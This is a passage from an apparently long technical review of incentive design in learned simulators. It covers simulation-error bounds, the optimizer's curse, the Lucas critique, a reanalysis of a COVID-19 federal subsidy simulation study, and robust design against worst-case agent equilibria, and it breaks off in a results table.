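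With e and d both 0.02, the bound for γ = 0.9 is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, out of a maximum value of 10. For γ = 0.99 it is 2 + 99 = 101, which is useless because the value cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr explain that the standard proof lets the simulator misplace a further d/2 of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead follow the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − d/2)^t after t steps. This gives the bound

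1/(1−γ) − (1−e)/(1−γ(1−d/2)),

which is about 1.0 in the first case and 51 in the second.

They also construct two processes whose values differ by exactly this amount, so nobody can derive a smaller bound from e and d alone. An error that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step can thus account for about half the possible value over a long horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that improvement has to come from simulator training rather than sharper analysis of the gap.

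### Agents that respond differently

The simulation lemma does not directly cover incentive design, because real and simulated agents may follow different policies under the same incentive. Write W(x, a) for real welfare and Ŵ(x, a) for simulated welfare. The real agents respond to incentive x with a*(x), and the simulated ones with â(x). Adding and subtracting W(x, â(x)) splits the welfare error into two parts:

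W(x, a*(x)) − Ŵ(x, â(x)) = [W(x, â(x)) − Ŵ(x, â(x))] + [W(x, a*(x)) − W(x, â(x))].

The first bracket compares the same behaviour in the simulator and in reality, so the simulation lemma can bound it. The second compares two behaviours in reality. In the payment example, the first bracket is zero because the completed task would bring a profit of 6 in both the simulator and reality. The second is −6 because the simulated agent works and the real one doesn't.

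The size of the second bracket depends on how strongly the agents' behaviour reacts to an error in their payoffs. In the resource fee, each further unit of water is worth 1 less than the one before, so an error of 1 in b shifts use by one unit. If each further unit were worth only 0.5 less, the same error would shift use by two units. At a threshold, an arbitrarily small error can change the agent's action completely. To bound the second bracket, designers therefore need to know how strongly the agents prefer their best response to the alternatives, as well as e and d.

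With several agents, the second bracket can be large even if every parameter is exactly right. In the earlier example of two firms that gain from choosing the same standard, the simulated firms might settle on A and the real ones on B. Both are equilibria, and calibration doesn't determine which one the real firms will reach.

### At most twice the largest error

Let J(x) be real welfare under incentive x, including the real agents' response, and let Ĵ(x) be simulated welfare, including the simulated agents' response. Let ε be the largest difference between the two over all incentives the designer could choose. If x* is truly best and x̂ is best in the simulator, then

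J(x*) ≤ Ĵ(x*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(x̂) + ε ≤ J(x̂) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the definition of ε, and the middle step holds because x̂ scores at least as well as x* in the simulator. The design chosen in simulation therefore loses at most 2ε. Lobel and Parr use the same argument for a policy trained in an imperfect simulator. The loss reaches 2ε only if simulated welfare is too low by ε for the best design and too high by ε for the chosen one.

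The guarantee is often very loose. When the designer overestimates the harm by 1, simulated welfare is too low by 1 for each unit of use. Without a fee, the error is 10, so the guarantee allows a loss of 20, but the real loss is 0.5. Most of the error is harmless because it lowers the scores of all fees together. The loss can be no larger than the difference in error between the best fee and the chosen one. The error is 6 at the best fee of 4 and 5 at the chosen fee of 5, so the loss is at most 1. In the payment example, ε is 6, the guarantee allows a loss of 12, and the real loss is 5.8.

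A designer usually cannot calculate ε, because that requires knowing the real welfare under incentives that nobody has tried. The inequality is more useful as a guide to where the simulator needs to be accurate. The simulator has to rank the leading candidates correctly, but it can be far off about designs that nobody would choose.

### Why the best simulated design disappoints

A designer who picks the design with the highest simulated welfare also tends to overestimate the welfare it will get. In the resource example, suppose calibration is right on average but estimates the harm as either 3 or 5 with equal probability. With an estimate of 3, the designer charges 3 and expects a welfare of 24.5. With an estimate of 5, it charges 5 and expects 12.5. On average it expects 18.5, but the best possible welfare is 18, and it gets 17.5 in both cases.

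For any fee fixed in advance, the errors would cancel out on average. The bias arises because the designer chooses the fee after seeing the estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option selected this way turns out worse than estimated on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With a thousand such options, it would average about 3.2. Two-level searches can cover far more designs than that, but similar designs usually have similar errors, so the inflation grows more slowly than the number of designs suggests.

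*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest average score. The inequality holds when the estimates are right on average. Estimates from a simulator with a structural error are not, and their bias can be much larger or even pessimistic.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, measured the problem in refugee placement, where governments match refugees to cities to raise employment. They built an artificial dataset that resembled a real one but in which no placement policy could beat random assignment. They then applied a published matching algorithm and estimated its benefit with the accompanying method, which uses a fitted model. The estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero.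 Published estimates of the gain on real data range from 22% to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues show that the false gains can be large even when the model is accurate and stable on held-out data, past assignments were random, and separate halves of the data are used to choose the policy and to score it. Two models of the same type, fitted to different halves, can share the same systematic errors, so a policy that exploits the errors of one can also score well in the other. Splitting the data would remove only the false gains that come from random noise, which is the usual explanation of the curse. Testing an incentive by retraining simulated agents from new random starting points has the same weakness, because the new agents are trained in the same simulator.

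The published gains may still be real. Bansak and colleagues, who developed the matching algorithm in question, responded with estimates that do not depend on a fitted model of outcomes. The standard method of this kind counts only the people whose past assignment agrees with the new policy. It weights each of them by the inverse of the probability of that assignment, so people with unlikely assignments count for more. The method requires past decisions that were partly random, with known probabilities, so it can be used for a platform that has randomised its discounts but not for a country with a single tax code.

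### The Lucas critique

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) gives a reason why a simulator can fail even if it describes the past perfectly. Economists of the time fitted equations for consumption, investment and prices to past data, then used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that these equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policies people expect, so a new policy changes the equations too. In his notation, the fitted parameters θ are a function θ(λ) of the policy rule λ, and data from one rule give its value only for that rule.

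His most concrete example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates treated the credit as permanent, but governments wanted to use it temporarily, to bring investment forward in a recession. Firms that expect the credit to end have a reason to buy equipment sooner, which they lack if they expect it to last. Lucas calculated that a credit typically off for five years and then on for one would, while on, raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implied. In the most extreme case, the ratio was about 7. He noted that these figures would be somewhat lower if firms adjusted more slowly.

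Economists disagree about how much the critique matters. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts two views. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique was of modest importance for models of monetary policy, while Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual statistical test cannot detect it in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) reports the argument that past relations remain usable when a policy change is small, because the public would take a long time to notice it. This argument is little help to a designer that searches every tax schedule from 0% to 100%, since the schedule it finds may be unlike anything in the data.

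### Whether learning agents escape the critique

The agents in *The AI Economist* adjust their behavior to each new tax, so Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes the Lucas critique. But the agents' utility function and the rules of their economy stay the same when taxes change. If a new tax changes real people's preferences or the rules of the real economy, the critique applies to those fixed assumptions.

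In the resource example, suppose a voluntary conservation campaign has reduced use from 10 units to 8, and a modeller who doesn't know the reason calibrates b as 8. The designer wants use to fall to 6. Simulated agents with b = 8 respond optimally to a fee of 2 by using 6 units, so the designer charges 2. If real users now feel that paying entitles them to the water, they stop holding back, b returns to 10, and they use 8 units, as they did before the fee. The prediction then fails because the modeller treated an effect of the old policy as a permanent preference.

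The simulation can also misrepresent taxpayers' expectations. Simulated taxpayers train alongside the designer for many thousands of tax years and can learn how it tends to change the rates, whereas real taxpayers see one reform and must guess whether it will last. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict people's responses to a policy only when both groups understand it in the same way, which is more likely when the rule is announced and well understood. So even if a simulation of fully adapted agents accurately describes the eventual response to a tax, it could be wrong about the first few years.

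Later work tends to claim less. *ADAGE* (2025), a two-level framework for agent-based models, presents adaptive agents as a way to help mitigate the critique. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less exposed to it because they can reason about a new situation, while conventional agents follow fixed rules. Using a language model removes the need to write down a utility function, but it makes the assumed preferences harder to inspect. A modeller can vary η in *The AI Economist* and see how the best tax changes, but a language model's preferences are implicit in its training and prompt.

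### A good fit and a poor incentive

A simulator can fit past behaviour well and still lack the information that determines the best incentive. In the resource example, the best fee depends only on the harm users do to others. Users ignore this harm, so their behaviour contains no information about it. The data do determine b, and a simulator with b = 10 reproduces past use of 10 units exactly, whatever value the modeller enters for the harm. If the modeller enters 8, the designer charges 8 and welfare is 10, the same as with no fee.

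Behaviour under one incentive may also reveal little about responses to another. Suppose a second simulator doubles the benefit of every amount of water. Agents in it also use 10 units when there is no fee, so both simulators fit the past data equally well. But a fee of 4 reduces use to 6 units in the first and 8 in the second. To choose between them, the modeller would need data from a year with a fee. More data from years without one would not help, however precise the measurements.

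Even when past incentives varied, a simulator is most accurate for situations that were common in the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma with separate terms for the model's error on its data and for the distance between the new policy and the one that generated the data. An incentive is meant to change behaviour, so a successful one increases the second term.

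Lucas made a related point about forecasters, who kept their predictions accurate by adjusting their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction. These adjustments work well for forecasting next quarter's output, but they hide changes in the underlying relation and make the model no better at predicting what a new policy would do. He concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate policies.

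Anand and colleagues argue that the mismatch can persist even with plentiful data, because fitting for prediction doesn't distinguish the features that matter for decisions from those that don't. Suppose one simulator of the payment example predicts a cost of 4 when the truth is 4.2, and another predicts 5. The first is closer, so a modeller who minimises prediction error would choose it. But it leads to a payment of 4, which the agent refuses, while the second leads to a payment of 5 and a profit of 5.

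Some incentives, when they work, prevent the events that would provide evidence about them. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* describes this problem for central banks, whose influence may depend on how they would respond to events that their policy prevents. A water authority that threatens to cut off anyone who draws more than 6 units has the same problem. If everyone believes the threat, the records contain no disconnections, so no one can tell from them whether users would comply or drill wells if the authority carried it out.

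## The pandemic subsidy study and its test of calibration errors

Trott and colleagues directly tested whether a learned incentive still works despite calibration errors. Their 2021 study simulates the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States from March 2020, with the federal government as the designer. The agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each picks one of ten restriction levels and can change it every four weeks. The federal government picks one of 20 subsidy levels every 90 days and pays the same amount per resident in every state. The simulator's parameters are fitted to real records, unlike those of the simulated economy in *The AI Economist*.

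### From restrictions to deaths and lost jobs

The epidemic part of the simulator is a version of the standard SIR model, which divides each state's population N into susceptible people (S), infected people (I) and people who have recovered or died (R). On each simulated day,

new infections = β · S · I / N.

The transmission rate β depends on the restriction level r that the state had about four weeks earlier:

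β = β₀ − k·r.

Each state has its own values of β₀ and k. In every state, an infection lasts 14 days on average and kills 2% of those infected. From early 2021, vaccination also moves people out of the susceptible group.

The number of infected people grows whenever β·S/N is above 1/14, or about 0.071. Suppose β is 0.20 in a state without restrictions, and the strictest restrictions lower it by 0.12, to 0.08. Early in the epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections would grow by about 13% a day without restrictions and by less than 1% a day with them.

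Restrictions also cost jobs. The simulator calculates a state's unemployment rate as

normal rate + softplus(sum of the fading effects of past changes in r).

Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the extra unemployment from going below zero. Each tightening raises unemployment and each loosening lowers it, and these effects fade at several speeds, which are weighted differently for each state. The state's economic output is the number of people still able to work multiplied by average output per worker. People who are unemployed, seriously ill or dead produce nothing.

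### Why a subsidy makes a state stricter

Each state maximises a weighted sum of a health score and an economic score,

α·H + (1 − α)·E,

where H falls with every death and α is the weight the state gives to health. Trott and colleagues inferred these weights from what governments actually did during the pandemic. The federal government maximises a sum of the same form for the whole country, with its own weight.

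The economic score uses the same curved formula as the taxpayers' utility in *The AI Economist*, but with η = 2 instead of 0.23. If x is the state's output plus its subsidy, as a fraction of normal output, the score is 1 − 1/x. The subsidy affects restrictions only because of this curvature. Suppose output is 95% of normal under loose restrictions and 85% under strict ones. Without a subsidy, strict restrictions lower the score by 1/0.85 − 1/0.95 = 0.124 points. If the lives saved are worth 0.10 points to the state, it keeps restrictions loose. A subsidy of 11% of normal output raises x to 1.06 under loose restrictions and 0.96 under strict ones. Strict restrictions then lower the score by only 1/0.96 − 1/1.06 = 0.098 points, so the state chooses them.

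The subsidy works by making the state richer, so that lost output matters less to it. This is an expensive way to change behaviour because the state gets the money whatever it does. If the federal government paid only states that tightened restrictions, a payment of about 2% of normal output would be enough in this example. *The Distributional Effects of COVID-19 and Optimal Mitigation Policies* (Hur, 2020) models a more targeted subsidy, paid to people who reduce their working hours. In Hur's model, this subsidy is preferable to an order that limits the hours people spend outside the home.

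Trott and colleagues also treat the states as independent, so their simulator leaves out infection across state borders, which is the best-known argument for federal incentives. In reality, a state that stays open infects its neighbours and has little reason to count the harm, much as users of the aquifer ignored the harm to one another. Without this spillover, the simulated federal government has a reason to subsidise the states only when it values health more than they do.

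### A policy that fits in a table

Trott and colleagues trained the federal government and the states together, with a procedure similar to the one for taxes. But their policies are log-linear, which makes them much easier to read than the deep networks that set the tax rates. The probability of choosing level j is proportional to

exp(b_j + w_j1·o₁ + w_j2·o₂ + …),

where the o's are observations such as the unemployment rate or the number of infected people, and the b's and w's are learned numbers. Each weight shows how one observation makes one level more or less likely. Suppose the weight on the vaccinated share of the population is 2 for a mild restriction and −4 for a severe one. When that share rises from zero to one half, the odds of choosing the mild restriction over the severe one rise by a factor of e³, or about 20.

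Well-performing policies responded strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates. This is plausible, because restrictions prevent fewer infections when fewer people are susceptible.

A government could publish such a policy and let others check it, which would be hard with the learned tax schedules. But the weights are harder to interpret than they look, because infections, recoveries and deaths move together, so a large positive weight on one can offset a large negative weight on another. A log-linear rule also adds up the effects of its observations on the log-odds, so it cannot learn that rising infections matter much more when unemployment is low, unless someone supplies that combination as a separate observation.

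### How well the simulator fits

Trott and colleagues fitted the parameters to data up to November 2020 and used December for validation. They measured the fit by the share of variance explained, which is 0% for a model that always predicts the average and 100% for a perfect model.

| Period | Unemployment: variance explained | Deaths: variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80% | 39% |
| 2021 | 54% | 35% |

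The figures for 2021 are a better guide to the simulator's accuracy because it was not fitted to those data. For unemployment, 54% means that the spread of the errors was about 68% of the spread in the data. For deaths it was about 81%, so the simulator predicted deaths only somewhat better than a constant. This is a serious weakness because deaths determine the whole health score.

A better fit would not have shown how restrictions affect jobs and infections, because most states tightened restrictions at about the same time. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 90% of states had closures, gathering limits or stay-at-home orders by late March 2020. Fear of the virus grew at the same time and also kept people away from shops and restaurants. A model that relates unemployment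 only to restrictions will count jobs lost because of fear as an effect of the restrictions.

### What the learned policies achieved

Trott and colleagues compared the learned policies with governments' actual restrictions and subsidies, replayed in the same simulator. The learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7%, and 33 of the 51 states were better off by their own measure. Subsidies totaled $35 billion under the learned policies and $630 billion under the actual ones, or roughly $100 per person compared with $1,900.

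The 4.7% gain is hard to interpret because welfare is an index whose zero point is set by convention. A rise from 0.85 to 0.89, for example, is a gain of 4.7%. If the zero point were 0.5 higher, the same improvement would be a rise from 0.35 to 0.39, or 11%. The numbers of lives saved and jobs lost would be more informative.

The worse results in 18 states are also surprising. The states are independent in the simulator, so each could have matched its actual restrictions and had the same epidemic. One likely reason is that they received about $1,800 less per resident, which lowers a state's economic score even if nothing else changes. Some states may also not have learned their best response, or a log-linear rule may not have been able to express it. Retraining one state at a time with everything else fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

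The headline result is weak evidence about the effect of incentives, because a subsidy of only $100 per person can hardly have changed what the states did. Most of the gain probably came from the states' own learned restrictions. Some of it may have come from not paying the other $595 billion, since the federal score counts subsidies as a cost but gives no credit for the relief they bring to households. A run with the subsidy fixed at zero would show how much the incentive contributed.

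The incentive matters more when the federal government puts more weight on health. When Trott and colleagues raised that weight fourfold, subsidies rose to $4.4 trillion, or about $13,000 per person. Here the designer does use payments to move states away from the restrictions they would otherwise choose. But unconditional payments are an expensive way to do this, since $4.4 trillion is about a fifth of a year's US output. A real government seems unlikely to choose such a plan over paying states for specific measures.

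The simulated subsidy also leaves out much of what the federal government actually spent. The Bulwark's *We Gave States Too Much COVID Relief* puts federal aid to state and local governments at close to a trillion dollars, so the $630 billion cannot include all of it. The states' fund balances rose from $122 billion in fiscal year 2019 to $343 billion in fiscal year 2022. The simulator assumes that states use aid to make strict rules affordable, but a state that saves its aid may not be doing so. However, some of the money arrived in 2021, when many states were already lifting restrictions.

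### Changing the simulator after training

To test the effect of calibration errors, Trott and colleagues trained the policies at the fitted parameter values and then ran them in altered simulators. They multiplied the response of transmission to restrictions by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and the response of unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The learned policies still produced more federal welfare than the real ones for most combinations of these factors, but not when the changes were large.

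Errors in transmission compound, so even a small range for it can produce large differences in infections. In the earlier example, the strictest restrictions lowered β from 0.20 to 0.08. If they are 15% less effective, they lower it only to 0.098. Over 60 days, with nearly everyone still susceptible, infections then grow nearly fivefold instead of by about two thirds. If a policy still improves on the real one after such a change, its advantage does not depend on an exact forecast.

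The policies' use of feedback probably explains much of this tolerance. A log-linear rule reacts to the infections and unemployment it observes, so if the virus spreads faster than expected, the state can tighten restrictions without anyone correcting the parameters. A fixed calendar of restrictions would lack this protection. The same feedback could help real governments, but only if their data are timely. Real infection counts in spring 2020 were late and incomplete, and the test did not add such errors to the data the policies observe.

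The test is fairly easy to pass, because the learned policies only have to outscore the real ones. Suppose that in one altered simulator the real policies score 100 and the learned policies score 103, while policies trained for that simulator would score 115. The learned policies pass even though the calibration error lowers their score by 12 points. Retraining the policies at each point on the grid would measure this loss.

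The grid also applies one factor to all 51 states. Real calibration errors would differ by state, with the estimated effect of restrictions too high in some and too low in others. These errors might partly cancel in the national total, but they would make some states respond to the subsidy much more than expected and others much less. One could test this by drawing each state's parameters separately from the range that fits the data about equally well.

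### The states did not adapt

A more important limitation is that the states kept the policies they had learned at the fitted values. They could react to new observations but could not learn that restrictions had become more or less costly, so the test leaves out any change in their best responses.

The subsidy example shows what this omits. The lives saved are again worth 0.10 points to the state, and the subsidy is 11% of normal output. The middle row represents the simulator the designer trained in. In the other rows, the output lost to strict restrictions is 50% lower or higher, the range Trott and colleagues used for unemployment.

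| Output lost by being strict | Cost to the state without the subsidy | Cost with the subsidy | Choice of a state that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.058 | 0.047 | Strict with or without the subsidy |
| 10% | 0.124 | 0.098 | Strict only with the subsidy |
| 15% | 0.197 | 0.156 | Loose with or without the subsidy |

In the first row, the federal government pays for restrictions that the state would have chosen anyway. In the last row, it pays and the state still keeps its restrictions loose. A state with a frozen policy might choose strict restrictions in all three cases, because that was its best response to the subsidy in training. The subsidy would then appear to work across the whole range, even though it changes an adapting state's decision only near the middle.

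Trott and colleagues also kept the welfare weights fixed within the test. These weights are particularly uncertain because they are inferred from decisions that governments made under pressure and with poor information. A state that reopened early may have valued jobs highly, or it may have underestimated the virus. If it underestimated the virus, its inferred weight on health is too low, and the designer will offer it too large a subsidy. Such mistakes hardly matter at the default weights, where the subsidy is small, but they could be very costly in the version that spends $4.4 trillion. Testing the incentive on that version would have been better.

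### Mechanisms that no scale factor supplies

Scaling a response does not help if the simulator lacks the mechanism that produces it. Bollyky and colleagues provide an outside check by comparing the use of restrictions in the same 51 jurisdictions with health and economic outcomes up to July 2022.

States that used more mandates for longer had fewer infections, which is consistent with the simulator. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Oklahoma, which used them least, would have had 32% fewer infections with California's policies (uncertainty interval 2% to 63%). The test range of plus or minus 15% looks small next to that interval, although the two measure different things.

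The evidence on deaths is less favourable. In the simulator, 2% of infections are fatal in every state, so preventing infections reduces deaths in proportion. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant association between overall use of mandates and death rates. They suggest that older and less healthy people may have protected themselves even where the state did not require it. Death rates also depended on poverty, education and access to good health care. After adjustment for age and existing illnesses, Arizona's death rate was nearly four times Hawaii's. A simulator could represent some of these differences by giving each state its own fatality rate, but it would also need to model how people change their behaviour when infections rise.

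The same omission affects the economic side. Bollyky and colleagues found no systematic link between mandates and state GDP. Among the closures and gathering limits, only restaurant closures were significantly associated with employment. Employment held up better in states with less mask use and more infections, which suggests that jobs depended partly on people's willingness to take risks. In the simulator, a state can recover most of its lost jobs by lifting restrictions during a severe wave, because nobody stays home out of fear. If real customers do stay home, restrictions destroy fewer jobs than they do in the simulator, and the state needs a smaller subsidy to accept them. The lowest factor in the sensitivity test still leaves half of the fitted effect on unemployment, so the grid doesn't cover the possibility that fear caused most of it.

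These comparisons are not conclusive. Bollyky and colleagues studied associations among 51 jurisdictions, and states may have tightened restrictions because their outbreaks were bad, which would hide some of the benefit. Finding no significant association with deaths or GDP also doesn't prove there was no effect. But the results cast doubt on both links behind the simulator's trade-off, from restrictions to deaths and from restrictions to output. If either link is much weaker than the fitted one, the designer is paying states to make the wrong choice.

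Politics also affects how states respond. Bollyky and colleagues report that Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning states diverged after the first months, and that more of the Democratic-leaning ones brought mandates back when infections surged in the winter of 2020–21. A fixed weight on health can make one state stricter than another, but it cannot represent a governor who faces protests or an election. The study did not test subsidies on real governments, so it provides no evidence that governors would react as the simulated states do.

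### Hindsight and intended use

Trott and colleagues acknowledge that they used hindsight. They trained the policies in a simulator fitted to data up to November 2020 and scored them partly on the spring of that year. Governors in March 2020 did not know how fast the virus spread, how much a lockdown would slow it or when a vaccine would arrive. In the simulator, vaccination always begins in early 2021, so the policies could learn to hold out until then. Part of the 4.7% gain therefore comes from information that no government had at the time. A fairer comparison would fit the simulator to data up to June 2020 and score the policies only on the following months.

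The study also lists the independence of the states and the rationality of the simulated governments among its assumptions. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, a post that accompanied the study, calls the work a proof of concept and says the simulations are not designed to inform or evaluate real policy. Salesforce commissioned a human-rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation gives its results a "veneer of precision and objectivity". It also pointed out that the data do not distinguish people by race, gender or age. Two policies with the same number of deaths would therefore score equally on health even if one concentrated the deaths in a vulnerable group. This concern is realistic, since Bollyky and colleagues found higher death rates in states with larger Black or Hispanic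 populations.

No later study appears to have re-examined the subsidy results or repeated the sensitivity test. The Salesforce team used the simulator again in *WarpDrive* (2021), but only to measure the speed of new training software. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the public code repository is now archived and was last updated in August 2023. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues later trained a different system on data from 186 countries and found that it outperformed the average government response "within our model constraints". They too compared learned decisions with real ones in a model, so their result does not show how real governments or citizens would respond.

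Lack of computing power is no longer a good reason to leave the states' policies frozen. *WarpDrive* ran 60 copies of the pandemic simulator at once on a single graphics processor, 24 times as fast as a conventional 16-processor machine. At that speed, a researcher could keep the federal policy fixed and retrain all 51 states at every point on the grid. The version with the higher federal weight on health would suit this test best, since its subsidies are large enough for the states' responses to matter.

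## Designing for the worst plausible response

Trott and colleagues altered their simulator only after the policies had finished training. A designer can instead build the possible errors into the search and look for an incentive that does acceptably well under all of them. If the error lies in how agents respond, the designer's problem becomes

choose x to maximise the minimum of W(x, a) over all a in A(x),

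where A(x) is the set of responses that the designer considers plausible under incentive x. If A(x) contains only the best response a*(x), this is the original two-level problem. A larger set makes the incentive safer, but usually lowers welfare when the agents respond as predicted.

### Incentives tuned to one response

In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) illustrate the danger with a small example they call Samuelson's game. The designer chooses T or B, and the agent chooses L or R.

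| Designer's choice | Agent chooses L | Agent chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| T | Designer 100, agent 100 | Designer 50, agent 99 |
| B | Designer 99, agent 100 | Designer 99, agent 99 |

L is always better for the agent, so a designer that trusts the agent to choose L will choose T and expect 100. But R is only 1 worse for the agent. If the agent chooses R by mistake, or because the designer has the agent's payoffs slightly wrong, T gives the designer only 50. B gives 99 either way, so T is better on average only if the agent chooses R less than 2% of the time.

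With several agents, the prediction can fail even if everyone is fully rational. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the designer loses whatever they gain. Under the first design, the agents get 2 each if both choose 0 and 3 each if both choose 1. Under the second, they get 1 each if both choose 0 and 100 each if both choose 1. They get nothing if their choices differ, so both matching outcomes are equilibria under either design. An optimistic designer picks the second design and expects to lose 2, but the agents would rather have 100 each, in which case the designer loses 200. A pessimistic designer assumes the worst equilibrium, picks the first design and loses at most 6.

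A pessimistic designer can also go wrong by planning for exact equilibria. In another example from Li and colleagues, two agents choose how much effort to make and receive the same payoff, which rises towards 1 as their efforts grow. If both make no effort, neither can gain by acting alone. If both make some effort, each can always gain a little by adding more, so zero effort is the only exact equilibrium. The best incentive for that equilibrium gives the designer 4. But agents that make a very large effort get almost 1 each and have almost nothing left to gain, so they may well stop there. With that incentive, the designer then gets about 0, whereas a more cautious incentive would have guaranteed it 1. Li and colleagues therefore define the pessimistic designer's value using near-equilibria.

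### The worst coarse correlated equilibrium

Zhao and colleagues need the set A(x) to cover the different ways learning agents might settle, so they use the coarse correlated equilibria of the game that the incentive creates. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the agents' joint actions under which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution.

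In the earlier example, two firms each gain 10 if they choose the same standard. Suppose both choose A when a public coin lands heads and B when it lands tails. They always match, so each gets 10. A firm that committed to A in advance would match only half the time and get 5 on average, and the same is true of B, so this arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. The set of coarse correlated equilibria suits learning agents because many learning rules have a "no-regret" property, which means that the average amount an agent could have gained by switching to the best fixed action shrinks to zero over time. When all the agents use such rules, their average play approaches this set.

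To evaluate an incentive, the designer has to find the equilibrium in which it does worst. This is a linear programme with a variable for every combination of actions, which means ten billion variables for ten agents with ten actions each. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the game. Zhao and colleagues also cite a result by Barman and Ligett that, for some objectives, it is NP-hard even to find any equilibrium that is worse for the designer than the best one. Ordinary training might keep finding the best equilibrium, and the designer would have no efficient way to check for worse ones.

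Smooth games are an exception. Let c_i be agent i's cost and C the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes x and x*,

Σ c_i(x_i*, x_−i) ≤ λ·C(x*) + μ·C(x).

The left side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched from its part of x to its part of x*. In traffic, the condition limits how much other drivers can spoil a better route for a driver who switches to it alone. At a coarse correlated equilibrium x no agent gains by switching, so C(x) is no larger than the left side. Rearranging gives

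C(x) ≤ ρ·C(x*), with ρ = λ/(1 − μ).

If travel times rise linearly with traffic, ρ is 2.5, so total travel time in the worst equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible.

Zhao and colleagues use this bound to search for harm to the designer. Their algorithm sets a target for the harm and builds a record of joint play. In each round, it calculates how much each agent could gain by deviating from the record and how far the harm falls short of the target. It gives the most weight to the largest of these amounts, has no-regret learners play a game whose payoffs depend on the weights, and adds their play to the record. If both the original game and a version in which every agent wants only to harm the designer are smooth, the record approaches an equilibrium with at least 1/ρ of the worst possible harm, in polynomial time.

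For linear traffic games, 1/ρ is 40%, so if the worst equilibrium under a toll causes 100 units of harm, the algorithm may find one that causes only 40. A second toll whose worst equilibrium causes 60 might then look more dangerous than the first. The theorem shows that the search is feasible but does not ensure that the designer ranks incentives correctly.

### How much irrationality to allow for

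Zhao and colleagues then enlarge the set to approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than an allowance ε by deviating. This covers agents whose payoffs the designer has misestimated. Let u be the designer's estimate of an agent's payoff and ũ the true payoff, and suppose that they differ by at most γ for every outcome. If the agent is in equilibrium under its true payoff, then

u(deviate) ≤ ũ(deviate) + γ ≤ ũ(stay) + γ ≤ u(stay) + 2γ.

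The agent can appear to the designer to give up as much as 2γ, because the errors in the two estimates can point in opposite directions. Suppose staying and deviating are both truly worth 5, and the designer estimates them at 4 and 6. Each estimate is off by 1, but the agent appears to sacrifice 2 by staying. If the agent also optimises imperfectly and falls up to δ short of its best payoff, the designer has to allow for 2γ + δ.

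The published formula instead sets ε to the largest of several terms, including γ and 2δ. This doubles δ rather than γ and takes the maximum of errors that should be added. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives 1 instead of 2.5. The paper's proof, however, correctly equates an allowance of ε with payoff errors of up to ε/2. The mistake does not affect the experiments, because Zhao and colleagues set ε by hand there, but a designer that relied on the formula would prepare for too few responses.

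Another term in the formula is meant to cover far-sighted agents, which might accept a loss now to influence what happens later. For an agent with discount factor γ_m, this term is the agent's largest payoff divided by 1 − γ_m. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the term is more than 1, but no deviation can gain more than 1, so the set contains every possible behaviour, including behaviour that makes no sense for the agent. The claim of robustness to far-sighted agents is therefore true but has little practical value.

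For large simulations, Zhao and colleagues replace the no-regret learners with ordinary reinforcement learning and give each agent the reward

(λ·u − W)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 3, for example, the agent's reward is three quarters of its own payoff minus a quarter of the designer's. The algorithm adjusts λ during training so that the agent's estimated gain from deviating stays close to the allowance. In a small test game, agents with a larger allowance sacrificed more of their own reward to hurt the designer, as intended, and fixed values of λ failed to reach some of the same outcomes. This version no longer has the theoretical guarantee.

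### Results in matrix games and the tax simulation

The first main experiment is a repeated game with random payoffs between a designer and three agents, each with seven actions. Zhao and colleagues trained designers on several kinds of agent and tested each designer on all of them. Adversarial agents subtract a multiple of the designer's reward from their own, and risk-averse agents value additional reward less as they get more. The table gives the average reward for some of the designers.

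| Designer trained on | Original agents | Mildly adversarial | Strongly adversarial | Slightly risk-averse | More risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| Strongly adversarial agents | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| Slightly risk-averse agents | −20 | −112 | −222 | 404 | 464 |
| Worst responses, ε = 50 | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

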